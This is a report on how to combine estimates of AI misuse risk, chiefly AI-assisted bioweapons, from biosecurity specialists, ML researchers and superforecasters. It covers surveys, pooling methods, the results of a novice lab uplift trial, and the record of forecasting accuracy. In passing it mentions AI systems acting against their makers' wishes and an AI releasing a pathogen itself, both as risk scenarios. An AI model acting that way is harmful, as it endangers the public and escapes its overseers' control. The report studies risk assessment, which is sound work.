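# Combining the judgments of biosecurity specialists, machine learning researchers and superforecasters on AI misuse risk

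## Who is asked about AI misuse risk, and what are they asked?

AI misuse risk is the probability that people will deliberately use artificial intelligence to cause serious harm. Most estimates of it concern biological weapons, and fewer concern cyberattacks. AI developers need at least a rough estimate to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards, and governments need one to write rules for developers. The usual way to get an estimate is to ask people who might know, mainly biosecurity specialists, machine learning researchers and superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts. Their answers can differ by a factor of ten or more, so whoever asks them has to decide how to handle the disagreement.

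### Why anyone has to ask

To apply their own safety policies, AI developers need someone to judge how much a model adds to a danger that existed before it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording of three companies' thresholds. OpenAI's "High" category for biology applies to a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's threshold is based on additional expected harm at a severe scale. Anthropic's lower threshold concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, and Anthropic has conceded that it cannot easily be sure whether a model passes the company's threshold.

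Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, indicate whether a capability exists. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), an account of a workshop with 22 experts, explains that benchmarks are poor guides to how likely anyone is to use that capability or how bad the result would be. A historical record would help with both, but the catastrophes in question have not happened. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* attributes the continuing disagreement among informed people to the lack of a historical record.

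So developers and governments fall back on elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts. Formal models still need it. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* describes a method for converting capability test results into an annual risk, and its inputs include expert estimates and historical case studies. Jackson and colleagues think reliance on elicitation is growing partly to compensate for weak tests. They also warn that experts struggle to give informed answers when they have no data to start from.

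### The three communities

Biosecurity specialists work on preventing harm from pathogens, and many of them, though not all, have laboratory experience. They know most about the obstacles an attacker would face. Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* draws on interviews with professionals who have spent decades in laboratories. It contrasts these practitioners, who start from whatever limits an attacker, with AI researchers, who look for ways AI could help one. Motive also matters, because other weapons are cheaper and easier to control for almost any aim an attacker might have. Olvera interviewed only practitioners, so the contrast reflects their view of AI researchers.

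The label "biosecurity specialist" covers people with different backgrounds. The largest survey on the subject, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), included 46 of them. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, they included faculty of top-ranked molecular biology labs, think tank researchers and people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity. Of the 46, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and hands-on laboratory biology, 24% in biosecurity alone and 17% in laboratory biology alone. The same institute had earlier run the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 contest in which specialists and superforecasters forecast global catastrophes and tried to change each other's minds. Eight of its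 14 "biorisk experts" were graduate students, and the most common field was health security, according to Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* Anterola and colleagues would also include people who know biological weapons programs and people who work in biodefense.

Many of these specialists do not follow AI closely. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought that useful estimates need both deep knowledge of the domain and a good understanding of AI development, and that very few people have both. Specialists may also have little practice stating probabilities. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes some remedies: simple calibration exercises, carefully worded questions, and superforecasters who probe the specialists' reasons during discussion.

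Machine learning researchers, by contrast, know how quickly AI systems improve, what test scores show and how well safeguards hold up, but few have worked in a biology laboratory or studied terrorists. They are also the group that surveys on biological misuse most often leave out. Williams and colleagues surveyed the 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters, and Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity specialists and 17 virologists. Neither survey had a separate panel of machine learning researchers. Large surveys of AI researchers exist, but they asked a different question. The best-known figure, from 1,321 AI researchers, is for existential risk from AI as a whole, and a misuse estimate can't be derived from it.

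Superforecasters are chosen for their forecasting record. Those in the 2022 tournament had either been named superforecasters in a 2015 study or finished near the top of later contests run by the company Good Judgment. The organizers of the 2025 survey invited people who had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Superforecasters are practiced at starting from base rates (how often something has happened before) and at distinguishing between small probabilities, but they don't know biology or AI in depth. Their record also consists largely of questions that resolved soon after they answered. Jackson and colleagues consider it an open question whether superforecasters can judge how far a given AI capability would help an attacker, although the workshop's participants accepted that some superforecasters match specialists on certain estimation tasks.

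The makeup of an expert panel depends on who agrees to take part as well as who qualifies. The tournament's organizers recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk, and Williams cautions against treating its biorisk experts as representative of their field. About 42% of all the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism community, which has a strong interest in such risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a figure from the tournament's report quoted in the discussion under Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. All 14 biorisk experts completed the survey on extinction and catastrophe before the tournament, but only seven completed it afterwards, so a median reported for biorisk experts can be based on seven people. The number of superforecasters completing the survey fell from 89 to 73.

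### One question, taken apart

Williams and colleagues asked how likely it is that a human-caused epidemic will kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median specialist answered 0.3%.

That figure is an annual probability. If the risk stayed at 0.3% every year, it would come to about 3% over a decade. It is easy to compare surveys incorrectly because they cover different time periods and sizes of disaster. In the 2022 tournament, for example, the organizers asked about a pathogen killing more than 1% of the world's population within five years, and about human extinction by 2100. Those answers can't be averaged with an annual probability of 100,000 deaths.

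The 0.3% is also a baseline risk, estimated without assuming any particular new AI capability. The researchers then asked for conditional forecasts, which are probabilities that assume something else has happened. The median specialist put the 2028 risk at 1.5%, five times the baseline, assuming that in the first quarter of 2026 an AI matches the best of several expert teams on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Researchers can also combine conditions. Under another assumed capability the median was 1.25%, and it fell to 0.4% when respondents also assumed safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders.

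The baseline forecast for 2028 already includes the respondent's guess about how AI will develop by then. Someone who puts the risk at 0.3% overall, and at 1.5% if AI matches the virologists on the test, must think that result has at most a one-in-five chance of arriving on that schedule, because a fifth of 1.5% is 0.3%. Most respondents expected the result after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists by April 2025. A respondent who stands by the 1.5% can no longer give 0.3% as the current risk, though one could fairly reply that a test that AI passed so early must have been a weaker sign of danger than it looked.

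Uplift is a narrower idea, meaning how much better people perform with AI than with other tools such as the internet. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, measured it directly by randomly assigning 153 novices to work on laboratory tasks for eight weeks with either the internet alone or the internet and several AI models from mid-2025. In the internet group 6.6% finished the three core tasks, compared with 5.2% in the AI group, a difference that chance could easily explain. OpenAI's policy compares a model with the tools of 2021, while the trial compared AI with the internet of 2025, so the same model could show uplift by one standard and none by the other.

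A large uplift from AI can produce a much smaller proportional rise in forecast risk. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of the AI group succeeded against 5% of the internet group. Although this is a fivefold uplift, the median forecast of a large outbreak only slightly more than doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%. An attack would require more than laboratory skill. The outbreak forecast also includes accidental releases, which the survey counts as "human-caused". A risk manager who wants the probability of a deliberate outbreak has to ask for it separately or subtract the probability of an accidental one.

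### Why past accuracy cannot settle it

When forecasters have long records on the same kind of event, such as rain, the obvious way to combine their opinions is to give more weight to those who have been right more often. Catastrophes are so rare that this record barely accumulates. Suppose one respondent puts the annual risk of an epidemic at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%. A year without an epidemic multiplies the odds that the lower figure is the better one by 0.997/0.985, an increase of about 1.2%. Ten such years increase the odds by 13%, and a century multiplies them by about 3.4, but a single epidemic would shift them by a factor of five the other way. This is too little evidence for weighting respondents by their records, and the calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same for a hundred years, which it surely would not.

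The distant past offers little more evidence. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament disagreed about whether to count only confirmed and successful uses of biological weapons or also attempts and suspicions. Most counted only the successes, which gave a base rate of zero for most of the bioweapons questions. Anterola and colleagues break misuse risk into the number of attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm when it does. Cyber analysts can check all three against vulnerability databases, breach reports and simulated networks. In biology none of the three can be observed, so an estimate remains a structured opinion that no data can correct.

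Some parts of the biological question can be estimated separately and do resolve, such as the date on which an AI matched the virologists and the result of the Active Site trial. In the 2022 tournament, 38 of the 172 questions have also resolved. Forecasters can be scored on all of these, but the data so far do not support treating a good score as a reason to trust someone's estimate of the catastrophe itself. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-term risk.

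### Turning several numbers into one

On the same resolved questions, the median of the participants' answers was much more accurate than the typical participant's answers, which is a reason to combine forecasts. Combining several people's probabilities into one is called pooling, and the three simplest pooling rules can give quite different results.

If three respondents put the annual risk of an event at 0.1%, 1% and 5%, the mean is 2.0% and the median is 1%. The geometric mean, the cube root of the three answers multiplied together, is 0.8%. If the event would kill 100,000 people, those figures imply about 2,000, 1,000 and 800 expected deaths a year. Changing one answer at a time shows which answers each rule is sensitive to.

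| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 5% | 2.0% | 1% | 0.8% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 20% | 7.0% | 1% | 1.3% |
| 0.001%, 1%, 5% | 2.0% | 1% | 0.2% |

The mean depends mostly on the highest answer and changes little with the lowest. It is the right rule for someone who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be the one who is correct. The geometric mean works in ratios, so the step from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the step from 1% to 10%. That suits answers spread over several orders of magnitude, but a single answer of zero makes the result zero. The median ignores how far out the extreme answers lie, which limits the influence of careless respondents but also of the one person who has noticed something the others missed.

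With real respondents, the choice of average can matter more than most of the evidence. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 1,321 AI researchers' answers on existential risk had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, so a fair number of people must have answered zero or close to it. A geometric mean would depend largely on what the analyst substituted for the zeros.

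All three rules also take the list of respondents as given. In the 2025 survey, biosecurity specialists would have had two thirds of the weight in a plain mean, because 46 of them answered and only 22 superforecasters did. An analyst can change the weights so that certain people count for more or each group counts equally. Another option is to split the question into components, pool everyone's answers to each, and combine the results. The analyst can also give each component only to the group that knows it best, so that machine learning researchers judge when an AI will reach a capability and biosecurity specialists judge what would follow if it did.

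## How far apart are the groups' estimates?

The gap between biosecurity specialists' and superforecasters' estimates depends on the question. In one study, the specialists' median estimate of the probability of human extinction from an engineered pathogen was 100 times the superforecasters'. In another, on the probability of an epidemic in 2028 with more than 100,000 deaths, the two groups gave similar answers. Individual answers also vary widely, often by more than the gap between the groups' medians. Machine learning researchers have given few estimates of biological risk.

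### Extinction and the long run

The widest gaps come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20%, and the median superforecaster put it at 9%. For human extinction, the median expert's estimate was 6% and the median superforecaster's was 1%.

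In the first of the tournament's four stages, participants forecast alone. They then joined teams that debated the forecasts and wrote the strongest arguments for the team's median and for higher and lower answers. The organizers gave prizes for good written reasoning and rewarded accuracy. Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so for dates after 2030 the organizers used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say and scored better the closer those predictions were.

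The organizers left the questions about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens out of this process because they worried that written arguments about engineered pathogens could spread dangerous information. They asked these questions only in separate surveys before and after the tournament, and did not collect reasons for the answers. A catastrophe meant that at least 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people remain. The table shows group medians for 2100. The pathogen figures come from Williams and the AI figures from Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute. "Experts" means biorisk experts in the pathogen rows and AI experts in the AI rows.

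| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' median ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pathogen, catastrophe | 1% | 0.85% | 0.85 |
| Engineered pathogen, catastrophe | 0.8% | 3% | 3.8 |
| Natural pathogen, extinction | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 5.6 |
| Engineered pathogen, extinction | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |
| AI, catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| AI, extinction | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |

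The same few biorisk experts answered all four pathogen questions, so the makeup of the panel can't be the whole reason that the gap is tiny on one question and enormous on another. Dividing a group's median extinction estimate by its median catastrophe estimate gives a rough share of catastrophes that would end in extinction. For engineered pathogens, that share is about one in 80 for the superforecasters and one in three for the biorisk experts. For AI, the shares are much closer, at 18% for superforecasters and 25% for experts. This suggests that the groups mostly disagree about whether an AI catastrophe will happen, but about how bad an engineered pathogen catastrophe could get. These shares are only approximate because the median respondent on one question may not be the median respondent on the other.

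The 100-fold gap also depends on the seven biorisk experts who returned for the second survey. Their median of 1% is the fourth highest of seven answers, so it is one person's estimate. In the first survey, which all 14 experts answered, the superforecasters' median was about ten times higher than in the second and the experts' was slightly lower, so the gap was closer to tenfold.

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023), the tournament's full report, finds the largest disagreement on AI. This is true in percentage points, since the groups are about 10 points apart on an AI catastrophe and only 1 point apart on extinction from an engineered pathogen. But the ratio between the groups' estimates is much larger on the pathogen question. The difference in points matters to a risk manager who multiplies probabilities by deaths, while the ratio is probably more useful for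 judging whether two people see the world in the same way.

The ratio also depends on the date. The AI experts' median estimate for an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 0.35%, 35 times the superforecasters' 0.01%. The ratio is about seven for a catastrophe by 2050 and under six for one by 2100. The AI questions cover every way AI might kill people, including systems acting against their makers' wishes, so the share of these figures due to misuse is unknown.

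### Counting attacks

The tournament also asked directly about biological weapons, and the biorisk experts gave lower estimates than the superforecasters for the largest attacks. Asked how many attacks killing at least 100,000 people would occur by 2050, the superforecasters gave median answers of 0.15 for attacks by states and 0.038 for attacks by others. The biorisk experts' median was zero for both.

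For smaller attacks, those that kill at least 1,000 people, the order reversed. The experts expected 3.4 such attacks by 2050, two of them by non-state groups, while the superforecasters expected two in total. The estimates were close for laboratory escapes that kill at least 1,000 people, with the experts expecting 0.5 and the superforecasters 0.68.

A median of zero means only that at least half the group answered zero, but it is hard to reconcile with the same group's 1% for extinction from an engineered pathogen. Williams suggests that the experts may not have connected their overall estimates to their estimates of particular routes. They may also have had in mind a route that the questions left out, such as an AI releasing a pathogen itself. The extinction question also runs 50 years longer, which probably matters too. Whatever the reason, it is too simple to say that specialists are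 more worried than superforecasters, even in this tournament.

### An epidemic in 2028

The gap between specialists and superforecasters nearly disappeared on the 2025 survey's question about an epidemic in 2028. Between December 2024 and February 2025, Williams and colleagues asked how the risk would change under thirteen possible AI capabilities. Some raised the specialists' median estimate from 0.3% to around 1.5%, about as much as AI matching the virologists did, and the superforecasters' results were similar.

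This is better evidence of agreement than one matching number would be. Two groups might both estimate 0.3% by luck, or because people tend to write down small numbers like that when unsure. They are less likely to agree by luck on how far the risk would then rise.

The reason the 2022 and 2025 results differ so much is unclear, because several things changed at once. The 2025 question was about a much smaller disaster and a single year in the near future. In 2025, 78% of the specialists had doctorates and most had studied biology or medicine, whereas the 2022 specialists were mainly graduate students and policy researchers. AI also improved a great deal between the two years, which could have changed either group's estimates.

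The tournament's question about large attacks allows a rough comparison over time. The superforecasters' two medians add up to about 0.19 attacks over the 28 years to 2050, or roughly 0.7% a year. That is about twice the later survey's 0.3% for 2028, although the tournament's question left out accidents. The biorisk experts' median instead rose, from zero in 2022 to 0.3% a year in 2025. Adding medians is crude and the two studies asked different people, so the comparison shows only that the two groups' answers on this kind of event were not far apart in absolute terms either time.

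In a smaller exercise for *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, six subject specialists and five superforecasters estimated the annual chance of a narrower event, an epidemic caused by an individual or a very small group. Their median estimate was 0.1%, or 0.6% if AI gave such attackers substantial help with both laboratory work and planning. Both medians were close to the report's own estimates, but the participants gave theirs while reviewing the report, so the agreement is weaker evidence than if they had answered independently.

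### Why 21% and 0.3% are not rival answers

A Delphi survey produced a far higher figure. In this kind of survey, people answer in rounds, see others' anonymous answers and reasons, and may revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries about 24 risks, in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. For "weapons and cyberattacks", they gave the catastrophic level 21% on average, assuming that governments and companies took no new measures against AI risk.

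Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions on AI risk or governance. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's public summary, lists professors, policymakers, staff of government AI safety institutes, and risk managers from banks and other large companies. Only nine participants said they worked at a frontier AI company. Of the 272 participants, 84 claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks, so the 21% comes from at most 84 people. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than others in their field, and that rating only their own specialty may add to this.

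A 21% chance over five years is equivalent to about 4.6% a year, because five years at 4.6% leave a 79% chance that nothing happens. That is about 15 times the 0.3% from the 2025 survey. However, the two studies measured different things, so this gap doesn't show that AI experts think the danger is 15 times greater than biosecurity specialists do.

Much of this comes from how the outcome is defined. The Delphi's category combines malware, autonomous weapons, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It counts harm as catastrophic if it reaches at least one million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or a comparable harm to something intangible such as democracy or privacy. The researchers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot, because damage in some of the categories already exceeded that. An expert could therefore give 21% while thinking mostly about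 expensive cyberattacks and believing that a deadly epidemic is very unlikely.

The Delphi team also reported a mean, while the biorisk studies reported medians. If six of ten experts answered 5%, two answered 30% and two answered 60%, the mean would be 21% and the median 5%. The Delphi's answers may not have followed this pattern, but Saeri and colleagues did find sharp disagreement over how much probability to assign to the catastrophic level. The study's 95% interval, from 15.1% to 27.5%, describes uncertainty about the mean and does not show how widely the experts' answers varied.

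Other differences work in the opposite direction. The Delphi counts only harm that people cause deliberately with AI's help. The 2025 survey's event is broader in that respect, because a "human-caused" epidemic need not be deliberate or involve AI. The next table compares the main definitions.

| Study | Event | Period | Deliberate harm only? | AI must play a part? | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
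| Williams, on the 2022 tournament | Engineered pathogen kills at least 10% of humanity | To 2100 | No | No | Medians: 0.8% for superforecasters, 3% for biorisk experts |
| Williams and colleagues | Human-caused epidemic kills over 100,000 people | 2028 | No | No | Specialists' median: 0.3% |
| *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* | An individual or very small group causes an epidemic | One year | Yes | No | Joint median: 0.1% |
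| Saeri and colleagues | Weapons or cyberattacks cause over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable intangible harm | Five years | Yes | Yes | Experts' mean: 21% |

Some of these differences are easy to correct. Readers can convert a five-year probability into an annual one if the risk is steady, but they need the individual answers to turn a mean into a median. They can't separate biological weapons from malware in the Delphi's published percentages, because the experts never gave separate figures.

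Saeri and colleagues say that the tournament is difficult to compare with their study. The tournament defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths, and its two groups put the chance of AI causing one by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. Even careful researchers can mix up the groups' numbers. The introduction to the same study says that the tournament's forecasters put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%, but that was the AI experts' median, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Hadshar's account makes a smaller mistake, swapping the numbers of superforecasters and experts. It lists 80 superforecasters, but its tables show 88 answering.

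### What machine learning researchers have answered

Large surveys of machine learning researchers have asked about misuse, but not in a form that can be pooled with the estimates above. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey by the research group AI Impacts, asked 1,345 participants how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. In one scenario, AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses. Of the respondents, 73% thought this deserved substantial or extreme concern, the same share as for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. The share for the spread of false information was 86%.

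A person's level of concern doesn't show how likely they think an attack is. Someone can be extremely concerned about a one-in-a-thousand chance of a terrible epidemic, or about a likely attack that kills a few people. The survey's designers acknowledge that their results can't distinguish scenarios that people find likely from those they find disastrous. The 73% figure is the share of researchers who expressed concern, not their estimate of the probability of such an attack.

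The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel comes closer. It is a three-year survey that collects probabilities from leading AI experts, superforecasters and the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. In its ninth wave, described in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the panel forecast the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, both from any source and as a direct result of AI. It also forecast smaller harmful events and financial losses from cybercrime. The cybercrime question concerns misuse, and people can check its outcome. But biological misuse was not a separate topic, and an AI-caused catastrophe need not involve misuse.

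The 2022 tournament put some biological questions to experts from other fields, probably including its AI experts. The published comparison, however, reports their answers only under broad headings such as "non-domain experts". All the expert groups and the superforecasters considered biological risk less likely than nuclear or AI risk to cause a catastrophe, but that doesn't give the AI experts' probability of biological misuse.

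Only two of the three communities have therefore given estimates on the biological question that could be pooled. Getting the third would require asking a panel of machine learning researchers the 2025 survey's question, with the same wording and the same year. The Delphi's 21% is a poor substitute because it also covers malware and financial losses, and its panel consisted largely of other kinds of expert.

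### Disagreement inside the groups

In Parry and colleagues' survey, the median respondent put the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%. The median was the same in the earlier biorisk survey, although the newer survey also counted an outbreak as large if it caused $1 trillion in damage. A quarter of the respondents answered 0.005% or less and another quarter answered 1% or more, so the middle half of the answers spanned a factor of 200.

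The upper quartile was about three times the median, while the lower quartile was a sixtieth of it. People who thought the risk was serious agreed more closely on its size than people who thought it was small. For an outbreak that kills 100,000 people, the lower quartile, median and upper quartile come to 5, 300 and 1,000 expected deaths a year. The gap below the median is larger as a ratio, but the gap above it, from 0.3% to 1%, is larger in expected deaths.

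These answers came from superforecasters, biosecurity specialists and virologists, so some of the spread could be due to differences between the groups. But Parry and colleagues also looked at the 15 people who best predicted the results of the laboratory trial, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity specialists. The middle half of their answers still ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, a factor of about 70.

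With so much spread, a group's median is a poor guide to any one member's answer. If answers in both groups follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and the middle half of each group spans a factor of 70, the standard deviation is about 1.4 powers of ten. Under these assumptions, a randomly chosen specialist would give a higher answer than a randomly chosen superforecaster 56% of the time if the specialists' median were twice the superforecasters'. The figure would be 64% with a fivefold gap and 85% even with the tournament's 100-fold gap. Real answers are lopsided, so these percentages are approximate.

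A group's median can also change a lot when only some of its members are counted. Hadshar gives separate figures for the fifth of each group that did best at reciprocal scoring. The top fifth of AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, against 12% for all 30 experts. The top fifth of superforecasters put it at 1.82%, so the gap between the groups shrinks from nearly sixfold to less than twofold. But the experts' top fifth was only five people, and reciprocal scoring rewards predicting other people's views, so it may favor those who hold common ones.

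Dropouts also affected the medians. Hadshar recalculated the tournament's original forecasts of extinction from AI using only the participants who returned for a later survey. The superforecasters' median fell from 0.38% to 0.225% after ten people were excluded, and the AI experts' median fell from 3% to 2% after eight were excluded.

Individuals are also unsure of their own answers. The specialists and superforecasters who reviewed *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gave a best guess and a range that they were asked to be 90% sure contained the true figure. For the annual risk without new AI help, the typical range was 0.01% to 1%. Someone who gives that range with a best guess of 0.1% accepts that a colleague who says 0.5% may be right.

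## Which group has been right so far?

No group has been the most accurate on every topic. AI specialists did better than superforecasters at predicting the speed of AI progress, although both groups greatly underestimated it. Superforecasters did better than virologists at predicting how well novices would do in a laboratory. Across all resolved questions from the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. These results concern components of misuse risk, because nobody can yet check a forecast of the catastrophe itself.

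### AI progress

In 2022 the tournament's participants forecast how well AI would do on several tests, and four of those forecasts have resolved. Three were about the language model benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table shows the Forecasting Research Institute's figures for how much probability each group gave to the actual outcomes.

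| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

The domain experts, here people who work on AI, gave the four actual results between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters did, but neither group gave any of them more than a 50% chance.

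The four results are closer to one surprise than to four, because the same rapid improvement in AI models lay behind all of them. A single surprise of this size would lead someone who began by trusting both groups equally to favor the experts by only about 3 to 1. If the results were independent, multiplying the four ratios together would favor the experts by about 65 to 1.

Forecasting researchers disagree about what the misses mean, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten. Some think forecasters made one large error about AI between 2022 and 2026 that affected every related question, and these researchers expect later forecasts to be better. Others suspect that the usual method, which starts from a base rate and adjusts slightly for the present case, works badly for AI. Forecasters might have done better to reason from a general theory such as scaling laws, the regular improvement of models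 as developers use more data and computing power. Superforecasters rely heavily on the usual method, so this would explain why they did worse, but four related results aren't enough to tell whether it is true.

An earlier contest supports the same conclusion. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews forecasts of benchmark scores that the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters working through the company Hypermind underestimated progress by the widest margin. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus were the best calibrated, meaning their stated probabilities fit the results most closely. By the second year, machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, while the superforecasters' were still too low. Knowing the field seems to have helped, but the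 Metaculus crowd, which anyone could join, did about as well as Steinhardt.

The forecasts were further off on the Virology Capabilities Test. The median respondent to the 2025 survey by Williams and colleagues expected AI to outperform the best team of virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had matched that team by April 2025, two months after the survey closed. Williams and colleagues also thought it likely that AI had met another of the survey's conditions, strong answers to long written questions about biological threats. Within a year, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were outperforming human experts on the virology test, according to the *AIxBio Horizon Scan* from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

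Specialists and superforecasters both expected AI to match the virologists later than it did, so no weighting of the two groups would have produced a good forecast. Pooling helps when people make different mistakes, because the mistakes partly cancel out. When nearly everyone is wrong in the same direction, the median is wrong too. Going by the 2022 results, machine learning researchers, whom the survey left out, would probably have expected AI to get there sooner, but perhaps still not within two months.

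Forecasters were still underestimating AI in 2026. Astral Codex Ten reports that top human and AI forecasters that summer gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem by the end of the year. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. In November, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, found while working with the company's model Claude. This miss alone would mean little, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, but earlier forecasts had also underestimated AI.

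### Laboratory work

Superforecasters gave the best forecasts of Active Site's laboratory trial, but the evidence that they were better is weaker than the medians suggest. Before the results came out, Parry and colleagues asked 77 people what share of novices in each arm of the trial would finish the three core tasks. The table shows the median answers, the result, and the success rates the trial's designers assumed when deciding how many novices to recruit. Those assumed rates come from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

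| | Internet only | Internet and AI | AI figure ÷ internet figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Trial's designers | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The 30 biosecurity specialists' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. Everyone overestimated the novices, and the people with the most laboratory experience overestimated them the most.

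With such small groups, chance could have produced some of these differences. Parry and colleagues ran t-tests, which give the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups did not really differ. For the AI arm, the probability was 0.065 when they compared the virologists with everyone else, and 0.239 when they compared the superforecasters with the two specialist groups combined. For the internet arm, the same comparisons gave 0.179 and 0.727. All four are above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

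They also ran a bootstrap check, repeatedly drawing new samples at random from the actual respondents and recalculating the medians. In more than 75% of the samples, the superforecasters' medians were the lowest, followed by the biosecurity specialists' and then the virologists'. Parry and colleagues call this ordering robust, which seems generous, since up to a quarter of the samples gave a different order. Still, if the groups did not differ, any particular order would come up only about one time in six.

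Parry and colleagues' list of the 15 most accurate forecasters, based on answers to 12 questions about the trial, provides somewhat stronger evidence. Ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity specialists and none was a virologist. If the 15 places had gone to respondents at random, superforecasters would have taken ten or more less than 2% of the time. But all 12 questions were about one trial, so a person who guessed that the novices would struggle would have done well on many of them.

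The superforecasters' advantage was mostly in judging how hard the work is for beginners. Five of the 76 people in the internet arm finished the core tasks, as did four of the 77 in the AI arm. With so few successes, the true rates could plausibly be about 3% to 14% in the internet arm and about 2% to 13% in the AI arm. The superforecasters' 8% for the internet arm is well within range, and their 16% for the AI arm is a little too high. Both of the virologists' figures are far too high.

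The trial is much weaker evidence about which group was right on uplift. Hong and colleagues estimate that novices with AI were 0.79 times as likely to succeed as novices without it, but the 95% interval is 0.24 to 2.62. Every ratio in the last column of the table falls inside that interval. The virologists predicted a smaller proportional benefit from AI than the superforecasters did, so on this measure they came closer to the result.

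So few novices succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which is roughly the effect the superforecasters had predicted. The designers had expected far more novices to finish, even after consulting specialists and running a pilot. They had also expected the cell culture task to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet arm completed it.

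AI looks somewhat more helpful on less demanding measures of success. In the AI arm, 68.8% completed the cell culture task, compared with 55.3% in the internet arm, and they finished about six days earlier. The difference in completion rates narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI arm also had more people reaching 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62). A forecaster who expected AI to help a little may therefore have been right, even though the main result shows no benefit.

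Between the second week and the last, novices with AI came to think it was helping them less, while novices without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The novices without AI were overestimating its help, much as the forecasters did. Both groups of novices named YouTube as their most useful resource.

### Laboratory work and screen work

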